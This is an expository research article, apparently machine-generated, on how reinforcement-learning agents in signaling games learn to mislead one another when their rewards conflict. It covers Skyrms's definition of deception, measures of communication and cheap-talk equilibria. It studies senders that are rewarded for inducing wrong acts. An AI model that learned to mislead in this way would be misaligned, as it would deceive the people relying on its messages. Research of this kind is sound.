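# Emergent deceptive communication among reinforcement-learning agents with conflicting incentives

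## How do learning agents come to communicate?

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which artificial agents start with symbols that have no meaning and learn to use them through training. A researcher gives the agents a task, a channel that carries a few symbols, and a reward for success. One agent, the sender, observes something and sends a message. Another agent, the receiver, acts on the message without seeing what the sender saw. When both earn the same reward, they often develop a shared code. When their rewards differ, the sender can sometimes earn more by misleading the receiver into the wrong action. Communication may then break down, or it may benefit one agent and harm the other.

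A message is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits at the receiver's expense. This definition doesn't require intent, but it is hard to test whether a learned message meets it. Small systems of learning agents are worth studying because nobody programs deception into them and most are trained without human language, so any misleading behaviour must come from the rewards and the learning rule.

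### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent receives an observation *o*, takes an action *a*, and collects a reward, which is a number that the designer's rules attach to the outcome. The agent's policy, π_θ(a | o), gives the probability of each action after each observation. The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers behind those probabilities (in a neural network, its weights). Training changes θ so that the average total reward, J(θ), goes up. Policy-gradient methods do this by following

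∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π_θ(a | o) ]

Here R is the total reward that followed the action, and E is an average over many plays. The factor ∇ log π_θ(a | o) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more probable, and R scales the size of that change. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at 50% each, with one adjustable score per action. If the action it picks earns a reward of 1, a single update with a step size of 0.1 raises that action's probability to about 52.5%. If the action earns 0, its probability doesn't change. Experimenters usually subtract the average reward first, so that a below-average result makes an action less probable.

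A sender's actions are its messages, so it learns to send a message more often in situations where reward has followed that message. The learning rule has no term for whether the message was true. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, describes one such rule, REINFORCE, as a way to train agents that exchange discrete symbols.

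The formula assumes that the environment responds the same way from one play to the next, which is no longer true when the environment contains another learner. Independent learners each update their own policy from their own reward, without access to the others' parameters, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this treatment is exact when the other agents stay fixed and breaks down when they are also learning. A message that earned a reward early in training can earn nothing later because the receiver now responds differently. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) had to turn off experience replay, the common practice of retraining an agent on stored records of past play, because the other agents no longer behaved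 as they had in those records.

Communication adds a difficulty because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already responds to it correctly. The receiver, in turn, gains nothing from acting on messages until the sender uses them with some consistency. Foerster and colleagues note that if the receiver responds wrongly to a useful message, the sender will learn to avoid that message.

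### Two states, two messages, two acts

David Lewis introduced the standard model of this problem in 1969. The state is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends message A or message B. The receiver sees only the message and picks act 1 or act 2. Both earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without a channel the receiver can only guess, and both average 0.5. With a perfect code both earn 1 every time. There are two perfect codes, since A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse, and nothing in the game favours either.

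*Learning to signal* (Argiento et al., 2009) analyses how two learners could find one of these codes without conferring. Its learning rule is simpler than a policy gradient but also makes rewarded choices more probable. The sender has an urn for each state, and the receiver has an urn for each message. Each of the sender's urns starts with one ball marked A and one marked B, and each of the receiver's with one marked 1 and one marked 2. On each play, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that message and takes the action marked on it. Both put their balls back, and if they won, each adds another of the same kind.

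Suppose that on the first play the state is 2, the sender draws A, the receiver draws act 2, and they win. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 2 and one for act 1, so A has become a weak sign of state 2. If state 1 comes up next, the sender is equally likely to draw A or B, but the receiver chooses the correct act only one time in three after A and half the time after B. B therefore wins more often in state 1, and B balls accumulate faster in the sender's urn for that state. One win for A in state 2 has tilted B towards state 1 before anyone has used B. The average chance of success has only risen from 0.5 to about 0.514, but each further win strengthens this tilt.

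Argiento and colleagues proved that under this rule the share of wins tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two codes arises half the time. Chance early in learning determines which code arises. A sender from one run paired with a receiver from another would have an even chance of failing on every play. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the change in terms of information. A message carries none before learning and one bit afterwards, which is exactly enough to tell two equally likely states apart.

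After learning, "A means state 2" is shorthand for saying that the sender sends A in state 2 and the receiver responds to A with act 2. These habits belong to different agents, so one can change while the other stays the same.

The guarantee does not extend far beyond this game. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, showed that with more states and messages the same rule can settle permanently on an imperfect code, in which two messages stand for one state or one message covers several. The code in their example earns 80% of what a perfect one would. The agents can also reach an outcome in which the messages do not depend on the state and the receiver ignores them. Game theorists call this babbling, or an uninformative equilibrium, and it is stable because neither agent can do better by changing alone. The urn learners drift away from it, but neural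 networks often do not. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agents often never started to use the channel.

They argue that in many tasks the receiver has one best act when it has no information, so it should ignore a nearly random message. If state 1 came up nine times in ten, always choosing act 1 would win 90% of the time. Acting on a message would help only if the sender used it more than nine times as often in state 2 as in state 1, so the slight tilts that start communication in the balanced game would not help. Bachrach and colleagues eased the problem by adding training terms that favour a sender whose messages vary with its situation and a receiver whose acts vary with the messages. This was harmless because their agents shared a reward. With conflicting rewards, the same terms would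 push a sender to be informative against its own interest, and its apparent honesty would partly result from the added terms.

### One state in which the payoffs disagree

In a version of the game with one row changed, the receiver still earns 1 for matching the state, but the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver picks act 1, whatever the state.

| State | Receiver picks act 1 | Receiver picks act 2 |
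|---|---|---|
| 1 | sender 1, receiver 1 | sender 0, receiver 0 |
| 2 | sender 1, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver 1 |

The sender and receiver prefer the same act in state 1 but different acts in state 2. Suppose they have already learned, under shared rewards, to use message A for state 1 and B for state 2. In state 2, the receiver responds to B with act 2, which earns the sender 0, and to A with act 1, which earns the sender 1. As long as the sender still occasionally tries A in state 2, policy-gradient updates make it more likely to send A there. The sender does not need to model the receiver's beliefs to learn this. A receiver that still follows the old code will take A as evidence of state 1 even when the state is 2.

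How long deception benefits the sender depends on whether the receiver keeps learning. Suppose state 2 occurs 60% of the time. With the honest code, the sender averages 0.4 and the receiver 1. If the sender starts sending A in both states, a receiver whose policy no longer changes keeps answering with act 1. The sender then averages 1 and the receiver 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 the receiver would get with no channel by always choosing act 2. But a receiver that is still learning will find that act 2 is now the better answer to A as well. After it switches, the receiver averages 0.6 and the sender 0, which is worse for the sender than honesty was, and neither agent can restore the code alone. For some games, signaling theory gives exact answers about how much communication can survive this kind of conflict.

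A game like this one, in which the players' interests partly align and partly conflict, is a mixed-motive game. Its messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, are not binding and cannot be checked. In Garrido-Merchán's formal version, the payoffs do not depend on the messages, so a message can affect the sender's reward only by changing what the receiver does. The sender is therefore penalized for sending A in state 2 only if the receiver stops responding to its messages.

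### Two ways to train the channel

Foerster and colleagues compared two methods, and much later work builds on one or the other. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the message is a discrete symbol, and the sender learns which symbol to send from reward alone. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will bring and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender emits a real number during training, which feeds directly into the receiver's network. The gradient of the receiver's error then flows back through the channel into the sender's weights, indicating whether a higher or lower number would have reduced the error. After training, a threshold turns the number into a single bit.

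DIAL performed much better than RIAL. One task comes from a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, can leave a light switch on or off, and must announce when everybody has been there. With three agents, all the methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a channel, while DIAL did well when the agents shared one network. In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to work out the other's digit from one-bit messages. RIAL failed to learn this task, while DIAL reached the best possible result.

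A small example from the same work shows why. The sender and receiver each see a random bit, and the receiver then chooses action 0 or 1. The reward is +1 or −1 depending on whether the sum of the two bits and the action is even or odd. Until the agents have a code, each message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often, so reward alone gives the sender nothing to learn from. The gradient that comes back through the channel also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so its contributions do not cancel.

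Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous channel turns the agents into a single large network, while discrete symbols keep them separate. With shared rewards, the choice of channel is mostly a matter of convenience, but with opposed rewards it determines what the sender can learn. In DIAL, the receiver's error trains the sender's messages. If the sender had a different reward but the training setup stayed the same, its messages would still be trained to improve the receiver's estimates, and its own reward would not affect them. A designer could instead pass the sender's own objective back through the receiver's network. The sender would then learn exactly how to alter a message to change the receiver's action, which is more than a real adversary would normally know. A sender trained from reward alone can learn to mislead only if it happens to send a misleading message and gets a higher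 reward for it. A lie learned that way is cleaner evidence of what the incentives produce by themselves, but a reward-only sender that fails to mislead may just have failed to learn.

Learning from reward alone also remains slow. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, a 2025 paper on coordination between agents, lists the need for many samples as a weakness of learned protocols. Like the 2016 work, it attributes this to sparse, noisy reward and the difficulty of telling which message deserves the credit.

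### From shared rewards to mixed motives

Foerster and colleagues studied only agents that all maximise the same reward, and the field largely started with this setup. It suited researchers asking whether neural networks could invent a code at all, since a shared reward removes every reason to withhold or distort information. The studies that Lazaridou and Baroni present as representative in their 2020 survey also use fully shared rewards. By then, some groups had begun to give each agent its own reward. The survey mentions Cao and colleagues (2018), whose self-interested agents negotiate over several turns, and Jaques and colleagues (2019), who placed five self-interested agents in a two-dimensional world. Others had built environments that mix cooperation with competition. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) still describes the typical setup as a cooperative task with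 a narrow discrete channel, so experiments in which the sender can gain by misleading the receiver remain the exception.

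## When is a learned message deceptive?

We can check an English sentence by comparing its meaning with the facts, but a learned message has no meaning apart from how the agents use it. Suppose a sender has learned to send A only in state 2 and later starts to send it in state 1 too. It may be misleading the receiver, or the code may just be drifting. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* starts from a similar puzzle and answers that symbols get their meaning from learned associations, as when a child hears "dog" while somebody points at dogs. But then false uses are also part of the pattern that gives a symbol its meaning, so it's unclear what makes them false.

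### Moving probabilities the wrong way

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that doesn't require messages to have fixed meanings. Let P(s) be the probability of state s before the receiver gets a message, and P(s | m) its probability given message m. A message m sent in state s is misleading if P(s | m) is lower than P(s), or if P(s′ | m) is higher than P(s′) for some other state s′. Skyrms calls it deception if the sender does this systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The probabilities follow from how often each state occurs and how often the sender sends m in each one, not from anyone's beliefs, so the definition can apply to bacteria or to a small neural network.

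In the following example, A and B are states and the messages are m and n. The states are equally likely. The sender always sends m in state A. In state B it sends m 40% of the time and n the rest. Then

P(A | m) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

When the sender sends m in state B, the probability of the true state falls from 0.50 to about 0.29, so m is misleading there. In state A the same message is accurate. Under the payoffs from the game with one changed row, the sender always wants the act that suits A, and that act is the receiver's best choice after m. In state B this earns the sender 1 and the receiver 0, whereas a receiver that knew the state would have earned 1 and left the sender with 0. By Skyrms's definition, m sent in B is deceptive.

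The receiver still benefits from listening. It is right every time the state is A and 60% of the time the state is B, which averages 0.8, compared with 0.5 without a channel. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggests measuring how far a message leaves the receiver from the truth as −log₂ of the true state's probability given the message. Before any message, the distance is 1 bit. It drops to 0.49 after m in state A and to 0 after n, but rises to 1.81 after m in state B, for an average of 0.60 over all plays. The receiver is therefore better informed on average, although the sender misleads it in one play out of five.

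### What the definition gets wrong

With more than two states, Skyrms's test for misleading messages is too easy to meet. He discusses a game with three equally likely states and these payoffs, the sender's first:

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. When the receiver gets the shared message, its best choice is act 3. If the state is 2, the message has raised the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender earns 10 and the receiver earns 8, whereas a fully informed receiver would have earned 10 and left the sender with 2. Skyrms therefore counts the message as deceptive.

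Godfrey-Smith disagrees that such a message is deceptive, because the sender has only said less than it knows. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, make the same point with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probabilities of the other two cups rise from 1/3 to 1/2, as in Skyrms's game, and you have learned something. Fallis, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), says that such messages only fail to make the receiver as well informed as it could have been.

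This matters for trained agents because researchers often give them few symbols. A sender that shares the receiver's reward but has two symbols for three states must use one symbol for more than one state, and sending that symbol raises the probability of a false state. Birch (2019) notes in *Altruistic Deception* that such a sender may be doing the best it can with the signals available. Martínez goes further in *Deception as cooperation*, arguing that some perfectly cooperative signaling counts as deceptive on Skyrms's account.

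Fallis and Lewis propose that a message is misleading only if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. There is no agreed measure of accuracy for three or more states, so some of those cases remain undecided. With two states, any probability the false state gains must come from the true one, so the old and new tests always agree, and m sent in B is still misleading.

Skyrms also doesn't require an intention to deceive. Philosophers have traditionally said that a deceiver must mean to cause a false belief, which would exclude most animals. The fork-tailed drongo, a bird, steals food from meerkats by scaring them away with false alarm calls. Birch counts this as deception whether or not the drongo intends the meerkats to believe anything. Attributing an intention to a small trained network would be guesswork.

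If deception doesn't require intention, something else has to separate it from a mistake. Skyrms uses the sender's benefit, but Fallis and Lewis show that his version of this condition isn't enough. They construct a game in which a misleading message earns the sender 4 and the receiver 0. If the receiver had known the state, the sender would have earned 0 and the receiver 10, so the message meets Skyrms's conditions. But the sender also has an uninformative message that would earn it 12 in the same state. Under the replicator dynamics, the standard evolutionary model in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average, the misleading message becomes rarer because 4 is below that state's average of 4.5, which makes the message look like an accident.

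On this view, a sender is deceptive if it keeps misleading the receiver because doing so benefits it. Birch reports a related proposal by Artiga and Paternotte, who call a signal deceptive if natural selection favoured it because of the misinformation it causes. Policy-gradient training offers a close parallel. If the sender becomes more likely to send m in B because the receiver's wrong act was followed by reward, training has reinforced misleading the receiver. A sender that sends m in B only because it hasn't finished learning isn't deceptive in this sense, even if its messages have the same frequencies as a deceptive sender's.

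Researchers disagree about whether the receiver must also lose for a message to count as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis would drop the condition because it rules out white lies and does not help explain why the sender misleads. Skyrms himself thought the condition mattered little. It seems worth keeping for agents with conflicting rewards, because experimenters often want to know about the receiver's loss.

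A harder problem is which version of the sender's behaviour the probabilities should come from. Suppose the sender in the example starts sending m in every state to a receiver that has stopped learning. Now m occurs as often in B as in A, so P(A | m) is 0.5, the same as with no message, and by the definition m is no longer misleading. Yet the receiver is now wrong in every B. Fallis and Lewis accept a similar result for female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate another species' mating signal and eat the males that come. When the mimicry was new, the signal made a real mate seem much more likely than a predator. At equilibrium it raises both probabilities in proportion, and they conclude that it no longer misleads. They later revised their view in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which gives a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does deceive.

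For trained agents, the sensible reference seems to be the code that the receiver learned to respond to. Birch's definition supports this. For Birch, a sender deceives when it exploits a response that benefits the receiver in a different type of situation, and that the receiver shows only because the signal makes that situation more probable from its standpoint. From a frozen receiver's standpoint, the old code still applies, and in that code m was good evidence of A.

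### Measures of learned communication

Researchers who train agents mostly don't compute any of this, and instead measure whether agents communicate at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) divide these measures into two kinds. Measures of positive signaling test whether an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and measures of positive listening test whether messages change what the other agent does. They tested several on pairs of agents that see both agents' payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time.

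Speaker consistency is a measure of positive signaling:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of plays in which an agent sends m and then takes action a. The sum is the mutual information between message and action. It is 0 if the two are independent and grows as the message better predicts the action. If the sender only sends messages, one would use the state instead of the action.

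Lowe and colleagues found that agents can have positive speaker consistency without communicating. In games with two actions per agent and payoffs redrawn every round, the score was about 0.20, and it stayed there when they replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. It fell to 0.03 when they gave each agent separate networks for acting and for sending messages. The correlation had come from the shared network, whose internal features already sorted situations by the action the agent was about to take. The score also doesn't depend on which message goes with which action, so an agent that has learned one symbol for "left" and another for "right" can systematically swap them without changing its score.

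Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but *a* is now the other agent's action, so it measures listening. It can miss listening because it averages over situations. Suppose one agent truthfully announces its move and the other always makes the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the best reply to a given message is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2, so the expected score is 0 even though the second agent relies on every message.

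Causal influence of communication is designed to avoid this. The researcher holds one situation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records how the receiver's action probabilities change:

CIC = (1/T) Σ_games Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ], with p(a, m) = π_R(a | o_R, m) · π_S(m | o_S)

T is the number of test games, π_R and π_S are the receiver's and sender's policies, and o_R and o_S are their observations. Under this formula, a message without influence scores 0. The published values use a different scale, with a minimum of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) when there are four messages. The agents with two actions averaged 1.408, and in 89% of games their score was within 2% of the minimum. Their messages correlated with their own actions but almost never affected the other agent.

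In the A and B example, this measure gives a perfectly honest sender a score of 0, because the sender always sends the same message in a given state. The sender that misleads 40% of the time in B scores about 0.49 bits. Weighting all messages equally gives both senders a score of 1 bit, because the score then depends only on the receiver. The measure also covers only the next action, and Lowe and colleagues leave longer-term effects to future work.

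The simplest test compares rewards with and without a channel:

Δr = r(with channel) − r(without channel)

Lowe and colleagues treat higher reward with a communication channel than without one as sufficient evidence of communication. They advise training a second set of agents without a channel from the start, since cutting the channel after training can make a network fail merely because its input is unfamiliar. Equal reward is only weak evidence against communication, because agents without a channel can coordinate by a fixed convention.

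Finally, a researcher can train an interpreter, a separate network that predicts from a message what the sender observed. Training minimises the average of −log q(s | m), where q(s | m) is the probability that the interpreter gives to the true state s. In the example, an ideal interpreter would give A a probability of 71% after seeing m. Its output depends on when the researcher collected the training messages. An interpreter trained on honest play will decode m as A, which reveals any mismatch with the true state. One trained on a sender that always sends m will give 50% to each state and reveal no falsehood. An interpreter can also extract information that the receiver never uses. Lowe and colleagues trained networks to predict an agent's next action and found that adding its message barely helped, because the payoffs were already enough to predict the action. Researchers have since used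 an interpreter on a team with one selfish member.

### Why the scores don't separate deception from cooperation

The table gives the example's scores, in bits, for three senders facing a receiver that always responds to m with the act for A and to n with the act for B.

| How often the sender sends m in B | Information about the state | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence (equal weights) | Sender's average reward | Receiver's average reward | Joint reward |
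|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Joint reward is the same in every row because each misleading message moves one point from the receiver to the sender. Causal influence doesn't change either. The two information scores fall as the sender misleads more, but a cooperative sender that has learned its code badly could produce the same message statistics as the 40% row. These limitations hardly matter when agents share a reward, since more influence or more information generally helps both.

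Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, noticed that some of their receivers did well by exploiting the sender. They argue that joint reward and causal influence cannot distinguish manipulation from cooperation, and they also require both agents to do better than they would without communication. In their game, the receiver has to guess a point on a circle. If it learns nothing from the messages, its average error is 90°, so an agent whose average error is above 90° is worse off with the channel than without it.

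That condition catches manipulation but can miss deception. In the A and B example, both agents would average 0.5 without a channel. With the 40% sender they average 0.7 and 0.8, so both benefit, yet one play in five contains a deceptive message. Noukhovitch and colleagues also suggest, only as a heuristic, choosing the training run with the lowest sum of squared losses, which favours an even split. If each agent's loss is its shortfall from 1, this would favour the 40% sender (0.13) over the honest one (0.25).

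A more direct test is to replace single messages and record each agent's reward. When the sender sends m in B, the experimenter replaces it with n. If the agents' interests conflict there, the receiver's reward rises from 0 to 1 and the sender's falls from 1 to 0. If they share a reward, both rise, and m was a mistake. The experimenter would also have to check how the original message changed the probabilities of the states. In Skyrms's three-state game, replacing the shared message in state 2 with the one for state 3 would raise the receiver's payoff from 8 to 10 and cut the sender's from 10 to 2, even though the original message had made the true state more probable.

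## What does signaling theory predict when interests conflict?

A sender that stops informing its receiver may be responding to its incentives, or it may have failed to learn. To tell which, it helps to know how much information the two agents could exchange at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Game theory predicts this amount. Evolutionary models describe how strategies change over time, and in some of them the strategies never reach equilibrium.

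### A biased sender

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a game between a sender who knows the state θ and a receiver who doesn't. The receiver takes an action that affects them both. In the standard example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks a number *a* and loses (a − θ)², so it does best by matching θ. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it prefers an action *b* above θ. The sender's bias, *b*, measures the conflict of interest. Messages are cheap talk, meaning they don't directly affect either player's loss.

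Honest reporting can't last here. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report θ + b. If the receiver learned to subtract b, the sender would report θ + 2b, and so on until the reports bunched at the top of the scale.

What can last is a coarser code. At equilibrium the receiver answers each message with the average of the states in which the sender sends it, because the average minimises its squared loss. Now take any two of these actions. The sender prefers whichever is closer to θ + b, so it induces the lower one in every state below some cut and the higher one in every state above it. The states that share a message therefore form an interval. Call the ends of the intervals t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. Since θ is uniform, the receiver's action for each interval is the midpoint. At a cut tₙ the sender must be indifferent between the actions on either side, so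 tₙ + b lies halfway between the two midpoints:

tₙ + b = ½ [ (tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives the equation that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4*, written here in terms of lengths:

(tₙ₊₁ − tₙ) = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, the N lengths add up to

N·L + 4b(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = N·L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

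L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The sender sends one message when the state is below 0.3 and another when it is above, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender prefers 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions.

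The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

| Bias b | Intervals | Information (bits) | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

When the sender's bias b is 0.25 or more, only one interval remains, and the receiver always picks 0.5. The bias also hurts the sender. With b = 0.1, it loses 0.0408 on average, but would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth.

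Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of payoffs. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

The result depends on a continuous state, which lets the sender misreport slightly. Wolitzky works through a version with four states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. If the receiver believes reports and the bias is 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by reporting ¼, because that puts the action 1/16 from the sender's ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, a truthful report puts the action closer to the ideal than a false one does, and full honesty is an equilibrium. Trained agents often have only a few states to report, so a small conflict of interest might not reduce the information they share.

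### Why the receiver is not fooled on average

A receiver that knows the equilibrium knows which states lead to each message. After the lower message in the example, it picks 0.15, which is too high for half the states below 0.3 and too low for the other half. Its errors average zero after every message. The sender wants the action to be too high by b on average, or 0.1 in the example, but it never is, so the sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b².

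The messages aren't misleading in a strong sense either. The sender sends the upper message only when the state is above 0.3, and the message makes all of those states more probable by the same factor. Each message brings the receiver closer to the truth by the measure Godfrey-Smith suggests, which uses the probability of the true state. The sender leaves out detail but doesn't indicate the wrong interval. Because the receiver can always ignore the channel, no equilibrium leaves it worse off than it would be without one.

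These predictions assume that the receiver has adapted to the sender. Suppose instead that it learned an honest code, stopped learning, and now takes every report at face value. A sender with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to each report, up to the maximum of 1. The sender's average loss would be almost zero, and the receiver's would be about 0.009, less than a third of its loss at equilibrium. The receiver does better when fooled because a constant exaggeration of 0.1 does less damage than knowing only which interval the state is in. This outcome isn't stable, because a receiver that started learning again would subtract the 0.1.

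It is unclear which equilibrium learners would reach, because whenever N intervals are possible, so is every smaller number, down to babbling. Wolitzky notes that with squared losses both players prefer the most informative equilibrium, but independent learners have no way to agree on it. He reports Chen, Kartik and Sobel's argument for expecting it anyway. Suppose the players are babbling with b = 0.1 and the state is 0. The receiver picks 0.5, the sender wants 0.1, and the sender loses 0.16. If the sender could reveal the state, the receiver would pick 0 and the sender would lose only 0.01. With two intervals the sender loses 0.0025, so it has no reason to reveal the state. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. But the argument requires a message that the receiver would understand as revealing the state, and agents whose symbols start without meaning don't have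 one. An experiment that finds less information than the table allows doesn't refute the theory, since equilibria with fewer intervals also exist. Finding more would be surprising, unless the agents were still learning.

### Conflicts that leave nothing to say

When one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. The same happens in the simpler two-state game in which the sender earned 1 whenever the receiver picked act 1. If one message led to act 1 more often than another, the sender would send it in both states, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. *Communication and Common Interest*, by Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), explains that when senders lie often, receivers have no reason to listen, and senders then have no reason to send messages.

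Honest communication is sometimes possible even when interests conflict. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The buyer will buy at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the value the buyer puts on keeping the money. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 0.5 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth 2/3 and buys two times in three. The seller has no reason to lie about the ranking, because it doesn't care which good it sells. A sender can therefore be strongly biased about whether the receiver acts and still be honest about something else. *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, a study of animal signals, models repeated encounters between the same individuals and finds that low-cost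 signals can evolve even though their interests conflict and they have no interest in coordinating.

### Deception that lasts

Equilibrium analysis takes for granted that the players have found their strategies. Evolutionary models start with a population that mixes many strategies and track which ones spread. The usual model is the replicator dynamics, which Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, writes as

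dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U]

Here p(A) is the share of the population that uses strategy A, U(A) is that strategy's average payoff, and U is the average payoff over the whole population. Senders and receivers can form two separate populations, each with its own equation. These dynamics are close to policy-gradient learning with very small steps. With two strategies and a fixed opponent, both the population dynamics and policy gradients shift probability towards the better strategy, but policy gradients move more slowly when a strategy is nearly extinct or nearly universal.

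Skyrms argued that deception can survive this process. In his three-state game, the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2, and the receiver answers it with act 3. A sender that switched messages would earn 0 instead of 10 in states 1 and 3, and 2 instead of 10 in state 2. A receiver that answered the shared message with another act would average 5 instead of 8. Rare deviants therefore earn less than the rest and die out, so the arrangement is stable. Both sides also do better than they would without messages. However, the objection that this sender only withholds information still applies.

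A second example, which Wolitzky takes from Lipnowski and Ravid, has a message that is misleading by any test. The state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver can choose act 0, 1 or 2. The sender earns the number of the act. The receiver earns 0 for act 0, 1/3 for an act that matches the state and −1 for act 1 or 2 in the wrong state, so it will risk act 2 only if state 2 is at least 75% likely. The sender has two messages, X and Y. It always sends Y in state 2, and in state 1 it sends Y a third of the time and X otherwise. Then

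P(state 2 | Y) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

The receiver is now indifferent between acts 2 and 0 when it gets Y, and plays each half the time. It answers X with act 1. Both messages earn the sender 1 on average, so it has no reason to change. In one play out of six the sender sends Y in state 1, which halves the probability the receiver assigns to the true state. If it did so more often, the receiver would always answer Y with act 0. The sender averages 1 and the receiver 1/9, whereas both would get 0 without the channel. Wolitzky doubts that such mixtures are robust. The sender is indifferent between its messages, so a slight change in its preferences could decide which one it sends, whatever the state.

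Biologists have found a related balance for signals that take resources to produce. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger published a model of partial honesty in 2013, which Quanta Magazine (2013) explained with peacocks. High-quality males always grow long tails, while only some low-quality males do. To see why this mixture persists, suppose that a quarter of males are high quality and that a female gains from mating only if the male is more likely than not to be high quality. If a third of low-quality males grow long tails, exactly half of all long-tailed males are high quality, so females do equally well by accepting or refusing them. If growing a long tail reduces a low-quality male's fitness by a tenth of what mating would add, and females accept one long-tailed male in ten, he does equally well with either tail. High-quality males lose less fitness by growing long tails, so they keep growing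 them.

With these numbers, a tail carries 0.31 bits of information about quality, but a female does no better than she would by refusing every male, so information can pass without benefiting the receiver. The balance also requires long tails to carry some penalty, even a small one. Without it, all the low-quality males would bluff as soon as females responded to long tails at all. The example with X and Y is therefore more relevant than the peacock model to agents whose messages carry no penalty.

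Partial honesty of this kind seems easier to reach than full honesty. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, found that in a model of job candidates who can send a costly signal of their ability, the replicator dynamics can spiral in towards a mixture of reliable and unreliable signaling. A state with no signaling is also always stable. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found that fully honest equilibria rarely emerge in this model and that the mixtures matter more. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, generated 1,000 random versions of a game about begging between relatives, each with an honest equilibrium that high signal costs could maintain, and ran each version from 1,000 different starting populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting population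 led to honesty.

These results depend on modelling choices. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, notes that some simulations of bluffing in animal contests produced lasting mixtures of honest signallers and cheats, while others did not.

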